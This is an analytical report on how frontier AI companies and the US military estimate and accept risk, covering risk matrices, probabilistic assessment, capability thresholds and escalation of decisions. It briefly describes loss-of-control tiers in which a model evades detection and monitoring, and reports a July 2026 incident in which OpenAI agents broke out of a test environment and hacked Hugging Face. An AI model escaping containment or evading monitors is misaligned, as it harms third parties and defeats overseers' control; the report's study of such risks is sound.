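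This is a fair reply to Cox's 10 percent figure, which concerns randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because a real team knows much more about its hazards than their codes show. It is a weaker reply to the reversal above, which uses the military standard's own definitions. A good discussion also helps little if the rating still determines which official receives the file.

Another reply is that the reversal misuses the matrix. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, treats the matrix as a screening tool and requires each axis to span the full range of outcomes considered possible for the system. A table whose top category is "one or more deaths" does not do this well for hazards that could kill a million people. Koessler and Schuett's extra category, "global," is a partial fix. Reliabilityweb's *Understanding & Comparing Risk* describes a more thorough one, in which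 both scales are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies the value, and the colors follow expected loss. Some industries routinely use matrices that cover four or five orders of magnitude.

An AI company that followed this advice with tenfold steps would need ten severity rows to cover the range from one death to the death of the whole human population. Hazard C would then rank above hazard A, as it should. But two risks with the same color could still differ by almost a hundredfold, because each could be anywhere within a tenfold band of probability and a tenfold band of severity.

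In *Back to Basics*, Wilkinson and David (2009) regard matrices as tools for ranking risks to decide which to reduce first, and object to sectors that use them to judge whether a single risk is tolerable. The military standard falls between the two uses. Its risk level determines who decides whether to accept a risk, not whether the risk is acceptable, so a mistake in the ranking can give the decision to the wrong person.

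*How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, that tested how clearly matrices communicate risk. Matrices did not always do this better than text. Labels that reflected the multiplying steps of a nonlinear scale improved understanding, which supports the logarithmic design, but using such a scale still requires an estimate of the probability.

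### Building a probability from its parts

Krisper would replace matrices with Monte Carlo simulations. Assessors would estimate each factor as a range or a probability distribution, and the simulation would repeatedly draw values from these estimates and combine them. The result shows how likely losses of various sizes are, and managers can compare it with the losses they are willing to risk. He admits that with this method, as with a matrix, assessors can easily overlook a factor.

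Probabilistic risk assessment is a well-established method of this kind. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space program and spread to nuclear power, where analysts calculate the probability of each sequence that could damage a reactor's core so that engineers can add safety measures at the critical points.

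Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted the method for AI. An assessor starts with a taxonomy of the system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, and affordances (the actions available to it in its setting). This is meant to keep the assessor from considering only commonly discussed dangers. The assessor then traces causal paths from those features to societal harms, including how a harm might spread or grow.

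To make the estimate, the assessor then divides each scenario into parts that are easier to judge, compares them with reference examples, and records the evidence and assumptions. Because historical data are scarce, the framework uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both severity and likelihood. A workbook combines the results into a report card with an overall estimate for all the risks assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues expect decision-makers to compare the report card with separate acceptance criteria.

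Broad bands for severity and likelihood allow arithmetic if they have numerical limits, even though they resemble the rows and columns of a matrix. Suppose an assessor judges that an event would kill between 1 million and 10 million people and has an annual likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. The assessor can add this wide range to the ranges for other risks, which is not possible with ratings like High and Medium.

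The pathogen case from the previous section shows what dividing a scenario into parts can achieve. There, the experts' forecasts for the year after release ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. Suppose the company now asks for separate estimates and receives these:

- 100 people a year have the skill and intent to attempt such an attack.
- 1 in 10 of them would turn to this model.
- 1 in 5 of those would get past its safeguards.
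- 1 in 100 of those would succeed in making the pathogen because of the model's help.
- 1 in 20 of the resulting pathogens would kill millions of people.

Multiplying these together gives a likelihood of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the bottom of the military standard's Occasional band, so the risk is High. If better safeguards stopped all but 1 in 50 of the attackers who try the model, the likelihood would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the risk to Serious. The company can see how much the safeguards reduced the risk, and an outside critic can dispute a particular number.

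The total is still very uncertain. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and all five were wrong in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 12. The likelihood would then be between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 85, which is almost as wide a range as the experts gave at the start.

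Multiplying the fractions is also valid only if each one describes the people who got through the previous step. Attackers who defeat good safeguards are probably more capable than the rest, so the company would understate the risk if it used the average attacker's chance of making a pathogen in the fourth step.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Most of the estimates in a calculation like this have to come from experts, and how a company collects them affects the result. In a meeting, people may defer to the most senior person or to whoever speaks first. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended the Delphi method, which is designed to avoid this. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. After two or more rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

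Delphi can reveal that two experts disagree because they have different events in mind, or that one expert knows of evidence the others have missed. But experts can also converge on a wrong answer. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and Krisper cites Douglas Hubbard's advice to check risk assessment methods with regular and immediate feedback. Forecasters of AI catastrophes cannot get such feedback on the final outcome, though they can get it on some intermediate steps, such as how many testers get past the safeguards.

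In late 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that use expert estimates. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they cause. Human experts gave some of the estimates in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts gave others. Both based their answers on AI systems' scores in tests of hacking ability, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. The results indicated that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends them to more targets, although the main effect varied among the nine models.

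This approach suits cyberattacks relatively well because they happen constantly, so the starting estimates have some data behind them. Its weak point is that experts must still judge how a test score translates into an attacker's success in a real network. SaferAI acknowledged large uncertainties and argued that publishing the numbers would let other experts see exactly where they disagreed. For pathogens, or for a model escaping its developer's control, even the starting estimates would be guesses.

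### What risk management for frontier AI still lacks

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They observe that the main risk management standards for AI date largely from before general-purpose models and suit narrow systems. They classify the open problems by three causes: scientists have not agreed on an answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies do not carry out what experts already agree on. The cause matters when estimating likelihood, because more research might improve a forecasting method but will not help if a company does not use the method.

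Before estimating likelihood, assessors have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are still immature. A system's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the products that other companies build with it. Most organizations, they write, do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A misuse that nobody has listed has no likelihood score, and any estimate of total risk that leaves it out will be too low. Ziosi and colleagues identify who is best placed to work on each problem they describe, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies, but they deliberately propose no solutions.

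### Whether to begin without an answer

The engineer in the MIRI article thinks these gaps are a reason to stop, writing that mature industries begin operations only if they can guarantee their safety at the required level of confidence. In well-run US oil and gas companies, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death, which is close to the average American's annual risk of dying in a car crash. For accidents that could kill tens or thousands of people, assessors extend the matrix and require several independent layers of protection.

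Some activities, such as crewed spaceflight, carry much higher risks. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1 percent. One engineer justifies these risks on the grounds that everyone involved knows about them and thinks the work is worth them. This reasoning does little to justify similar risks from AI companies, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk.

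For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and estimates its probability using the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question. The engineer compares this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Before the project's scientists had calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, Compton decided he would leave if the probability was above 3 in a million. The survey figure is about four orders of magnitude higher. The engineer admits that the survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, while industrial figures cover one project for one year, and that the comparison ignores AI's benefits.

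The military standard would have been more lenient than Compton. A 3-in-a-million chance of ending all life is Catastrophic and Remote, so its risk level is Serious and a program executive officer could accept it. If the chance were just under 1 in a million, the program manager could accept it. The military standard also has no rule like the one the engineer attributes to mature industries, since a sufficiently senior official may accept any level of risk.

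The strongest objection to applying the mature industries' rule to AI is that nobody knows how to satisfy it. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to do the calculation, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a highly capable model will behave. A company that waited for proof might wait indefinitely while its competitors continued. The engineer accepts the indefinite wait but, because competitors might continue, wants an international agreement not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until humanity can do so safely. The engineer roughly estimates that a ban would lower the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would lower it by another factor of 10. Even if the two together cut a 5 percent risk by a factor of 1,000, it would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

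The article asks less of companies. Engineers in mature industries commonly tell decision-makers how large a risk is before any action, what they propose to do about it, and how much risk will remain afterwards. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of that remaining risk, and argued that companies that say they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level should state what level they mean and why they are confident in it.

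## Capability thresholds used in place of matrix cells

Frontier AI companies generally describe an ability a model might have, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and commit to particular safeguards once a model has it, rather than placing models in a table of severity against likelihood. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls these descriptions capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations. Most published policies have them. METR lists eight companies whose policies also state conditions for halting development, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

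A company that uses a capability threshold judges likelihood once, when it decides that a certain ability would make severe harm likely enough to matter. After that, its testers check only whether a model has the ability. The company rarely attaches a number to the original judgment, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk it considered too much.

### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still basing its decisions on the second version, dated 15 April 2025, in September 2026. The framework applies only to severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It therefore has one severity category, compared with four in the military standard. The company's other safety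 work covers lesser harms.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" is the closest of these to likelihood, but it requires only an identifiable causal path to the harm, so a path with a 1-in-a-million chance qualifies as well as one with a 1-in-10 chance. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked capabilities in 2025 because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm.

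Each area has two tiers.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
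| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches the High threshold needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. Before release, it also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 text contained no standard for safeguards at that level, and it directed the company to halt further development until there was one.

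OpenAI's two tiers, High and Critical, differ more in the kind of danger than in its probability. A High model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented new way. OpenAI considers likelihood when it decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, test them against a stated level of effectiveness and assess the residual risk. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. No figure defines what counts as good enough, whereas military officials receive a hazard with a probability level attached.

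The first version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model above medium risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The company removed both lower levels in 2025 because they had played no part in its work. It also added a clause on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The clause is narrower than Fortune's description of it as a willingness to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after confirming such a release, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every company followed this rule, the least careful developer would determine the minimum safeguards for the others.

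### Tiers written for regulators

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, a much lower minimum than in the Preparedness Framework. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For the first two, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI considers harmful manipulation too new for firm tiers and prefers to handle it by monitoring models after release.

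Capability tiers are hard to apply to loss of control because some of them are defined by a model's ability to defeat the tests a company would use to assign it a tier. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of test methods. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

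OpenAI states in this document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three areas and considers both when deciding whether to accept residual risk. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, much as the acceptance of a military hazard holds only for a given configuration. But the tiers contain no probabilities. The estimates inform a judgment that OpenAI calls holistic, and they have no fixed weight in it.

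The EU's Code (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, permits capability thresholds in place of matrix cells. Companies that sign it define tiers for each main systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities, so that the company always has a further tier to watch for. The Act calls for measures that take account of the severity and probability of systemic risks, so the Code treats capability as an adequate stand-in for both.

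### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was the closest of the three to a fixed rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, which were meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It set no numerical limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

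In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite for which it cited lessons about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, is organized around a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. Its appendices include notes on the AI Safety Levels and commitments related to competitors. The policy still has capability thresholds, and an update in May revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

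The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and what the company has done to prevent it. A report can include a fuller discussion of likelihood than a tier allows. But it also lets a company argue more easily for continuing development, because no particular finding in it automatically stops development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below them in certain areas, a year after OpenAI removed its own lower tiers. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk once that risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+",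 which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google DeepMind's process includes a stage for inherent risk, which in risk management normally means the risk before any safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said the process addresses risks in proportion to their severity and ends by explicitly determining whether they are acceptable. The process therefore resembles the military sequence of scoring, mitigation and acceptance more closely than a simple list of thresholds would. Capability still determines when the more demanding parts of the process begin.

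### The first model at Critical

OpenAI's top tier was hypothetical until 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on tests and expert assessments, and treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act.

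OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the measures. OpenAI required its strictest security controls for all work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model that involved tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to better isolated systems. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, the largest run had restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI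 planned to make Astra available to a limited group.

This is evidence for capability thresholds, because the company slowed down without first having to estimate the probability of a disastrous cyberattack. An argument over whether that probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 might have taken months.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. When Astra came close to that level, the company was still planning the update and was writing security requirements while the model was in development. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls. The published framework contains no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether those controls were strong enough to lift the required halt.

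OpenAI has since added checks that do not depend on a tier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before release. The reviews are similar in timing to the military rule that someone must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it.

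### Deriving the threshold from a level of risk

Koessler and Schuett, whose 2023 paper left open how much risk is acceptable, took up the question with a colleague. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies first decide how much risk is too much and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They distinguish three kinds of limit:

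- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure but says little about risk, so it should only pick out models that need a closer look.
- A capability threshold is a better guide and should be the main trigger for safeguards.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. It would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

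They point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that were really defined by capability.

Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

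To derive a capability threshold, a company sets a risk threshold, traces how a model could cause the harm in question, and identifies the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. The company can then base daily decisions on the model's test results instead of directly on risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely this is. Considering likelihood could loosen some thresholds, since a dangerous capability poses less risk if attackers cannot access the model or if society has prepared its defenses.

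A risk threshold set in advance also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It lets the company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, which separately written capability thresholds may fail to do. The main drawback is that risk estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack without estimating the whole.

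The limit also needs a scope. Narrower categories need stricter limits, as with the splitting problem in risk matrices. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, someone has to decide which harms count, over what period, and whether to count the total risk or only the risk the model adds. If companies measure added risk against what they expect competitors to release, each could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

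Because risk estimates are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is estimated to allow too much risk, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is a sensible response to bad data, but it also lets a company set aside an estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds.

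### Pairing indicators of risk and control

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the cyberattack models described earlier, proposes a stricter method. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can instead be a maximum probability for a described event, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

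The company then translates this tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually a score on a capability test, though it can also be something outside the company, such as a rise in cybercrime that uses AI. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example how many users get past them each month. The thresholds are paired, so if the model reaches a given score, the controls must reach a given strength. For a fixed tolerance, setting one threshold determines the other.

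In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, must maintain a defined security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. (The paper's wording is "below $500M", evidently a slip.) They concede that current methods can hardly establish such a link. To build the test, they recommend a Delphi survey in which experts decide, for instance, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points.

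A company can also divide its risk tolerance among different risks. To build better coding models, it can accept more risk from cyberattacks, but it must then accept less elsewhere. If it cannot reach the required control threshold, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues are stricter on this point than Koessler and colleagues, who would let other considerations outweigh the risk estimate. Campos and colleagues also want each risk entered in a register with its owner, its level before and after mitigation, and its indicators. This register closely resembles the military hazard log.

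### An illustrative derivation

The pathogen case from the previous section shows how the two proposals fit together. Every figure in it is invented. Three of its five estimates (the number of attackers, the share who would turn to the model and the share of pathogens that would kill millions) multiply to 0.5 a year. The company has little influence over them, so it concentrates on the remaining two factors:

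yearly likelihood = 0.5 × *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and *c* is the chance that an attacker who does so makes the pathogen because of the model's help.

If the company tolerates a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year, *s* × *c* can be at most 1 in 5,000. Experts then estimate *c* for models with different scores on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the formula gives the limit on *s* for each score.

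| Test score (risk indicator) | Chance of success with the model's help, *c* | Largest permitted share of attackers who get past safeguards, *s* (control indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 5,000 | All of them |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 70% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 85% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |

The first capability threshold is a score of 25 percent, because below it the company could release the model without safeguards and stay within its tolerance. If the best safeguards available let 1 attacker in 100 through, *c* can be no higher than 1 in 50. The company may then release a model that scores somewhat above 70 percent, but must withhold one that scores 85 percent.

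The result is again a kind of matrix, with capability on one axis and the strength of controls on the other, and it has some of the same faults. If the company kept the 1-in-50 limit for every score from 70 up to 85 percent, a model just short of 85 would carry a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance, the company would have to apply the next row's limit to the whole band or calculate a separate limit for each score.

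Proving that the controls work is harder than setting the limit. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 attacker in 50 gets through, the company needs about 150 independent attempts that all fail. Each attempt has to represent a whole campaign by someone as skilled and persistent as a real attacker, because *s* is a share of attackers, not of prompts. For the last row, the company would need about 1,500 such attempts.

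The tolerance is also high by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. With a tolerance of 1 in a million, a company whose model scored 70 percent could let only 1 attacker in 5,000 through, and would need about 15,000 failed campaigns to show it. These figures also leave out the risk from other developers. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, so ten companies that each reached a limit of 1 in 10,000 would together impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

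Finally, the values in the second column are experts' guesses. If their estimate of *c* is three times too low, the true risk is three times the tolerance, and no test of the safeguards would reveal the error.

### Whether the tiers justify confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in April 2025 that the companies' frameworks imply unjustified confidence. A tier protects people only if testers notice when a model reaches it, effective safeguards exist by then, and models below it cause no serious harm, and any of these conditions can fail. OpenAI itself treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

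The last condition is relevant to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model Critical. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor all the training and inference (the ordinary running of a model) that used tools. A defender of the tiers can answer that the attack fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and that the company has since widened its monitoring. Still, models below the top tier escaped the developer's control, which is awkward for a system of tiers.

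Defenders can also point out that companies allow for error. OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure, and Google DeepMind's tracked levels are meant to catch risks early. These precautions make companies less likely to miss a threshold, but they do little about a lack of safeguards. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is difficult to predict.

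Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) object instead that companies borrow the language of military safety without its fixed tolerances. OpenAI's tier names show this borrowing. In the military standard, a permanent partial disability is enough for "Critical", and "High" is a risk level that depends partly on probability. At OpenAI, both words describe what a model can do, and "Critical" covers abilities that could lead to millions of deaths. An official who knows the military terms could easily assume that OpenAI's tiers include a probability estimate.

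MIL-STD-882E sets a procedure, not a maximum risk, but a program cannot alter the standard's tables without formal approval, or change who signs off on risks. AI companies write and revise their own tiers. Anthropic, for example, approved and put into effect five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but a limit that a company can change itself is a weak substitute for a risk tolerance.

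The main argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test whether a model finds software flaws, whereas a yearly probability of catastrophe is largely a matter of opinion. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. But choosing a threshold already involves an opinion about probability, because a company that allows a model to help experts but not novices must believe that helping experts is less dangerous. If the company published its probability estimate, others could dispute it. Campos and colleagues similarly argue that developers already set a risk tolerance when they choose safeguards, but in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret.

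Thresholds based on what is easy to measure can also be less closely tied to risk. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to the Ukrainian news report РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. To track progress toward superintelligence, the company favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score, possibly combined with other tests. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to build a weapon, but like training compute it is a poor indicator of any particular harm. OpenAI acknowledges that such scores do not guarantee control, and before developers cross the initial threshold, it would first require them to prove that they can monitor the system's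 behavior well enough.

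## Who may accept a risk: escalation inside AI companies

A capability tier determines which safeguards a model needs, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough and take responsibility for the remaining risk. In the US military, that person's rank depends on the risk level. AI companies' frameworks usually give the decision to someone senior, but few tie that person's rank to the risk level.

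### OpenAI's route from test results to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a closer study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by expert testers.

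If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards and the residual risk in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. All recommendations go to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

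The advisory group has less power than the military's user representative, who must formally agree before anyone accepts the higher risks. OpenAI's Leadership can go ahead against the group's advice. The group's members work for the company that wants to release the model, and under the framework they should keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. They may consult outside experts but do not have to. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework.

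High and Critical models need different safeguards, but they follow the same route to the same decision-maker. The only real escalation happens at a lower level, between models the framework does not cover and those it does. A minor update with no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold falls outside the framework, so it does not go to the advisory group. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides.

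### Seven companies beside the military authorities

The table below shows OpenAI's rule alongside those of six other companies, all in the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since revised their texts. In the Anthropic row, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who oversees the company's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

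| Organization and text | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or can overrule | Does the decider's rank rise with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E and Instruction 5000.88 | Program office and contractor; the users' representative must concur on Serious and High risks | Program manager (Low, Medium), program executive officer (Serious), component or defense acquisition executive (High) | No separate body reviews each acceptance | Yes, in three steps |
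| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision before the company goes ahead | No |
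| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Teams that write the safety case | The "appropriate" corporate governance function | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Staff who assess the model before and after mitigation | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Only if the officers choose to delegate lower risks |
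| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified | No |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | The team that runs the tests | Senior leadership | Not specified | One step: a crossed threshold brings in senior leadership |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Risk owners for particular areas | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

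None of the seven companies has anything like the military's three ranks for accepting risk. Microsoft has the most suitable starting point, because it rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical risk and releases a model only if mitigation brings the risk down to low or medium. A rule that sent medium risks to an executive officer and low ones to a delegate would fit easily into this system. Microsoft permits delegation but does not tie it to the level of risk.

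Amazon and xAI both set conditions for halting a release, but METR's list of policies with conditions for halting development includes neither company's. The military procedure, by contrast, requires someone to accept the risk before a test exposes anyone to it.

### Why companies send everything to the top

The military's ranks for accepting risks save senior officials' time, since a large program may log hundreds of hazards, most of them minor. They also send the largest risks to people who are further from the program's daily schedule and budget.

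AI companies have less need to delegate risk decisions to save executives' time. A company releases only a few frontier models a year, so its chief executive can consider each one. If every severe risk goes to the chief executive, a difficult case cannot be passed down to someone more compliant, and nobody can lower a risk score to keep the decision with a more lenient official, as is possible under the military matrix.

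The second purpose is harder to achieve inside a company. A program executive officer oversees many programs, so a delay to one matters less to that officer than to its manager. A chief executive is more responsible for revenue than anyone lower down, so sending a decision up does not remove it from commercial pressure. If every High decision already goes to the chief executive, a Critical one can only go higher by going to the board or an authority outside the company.

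### A named owner for each risk

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, whose paired indicators appeared in the previous section, also propose a risk owner, defined as "a person personally responsible for the management of a particular risk". A company might make one person responsible for the risk that its models help someone build a pathogen, and another for the risk of large cyberattacks. Their structure also includes board-level oversight of senior management and an independent audit function.

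Giving each risk a personal owner addresses a weakness in committee decisions, where each member can assume that someone else has checked the details. The owner would track the indicators, notice when a model's score required stronger controls, and be accountable if those controls were late. The military hazard log serves a similar purpose by recording who accepted each risk.

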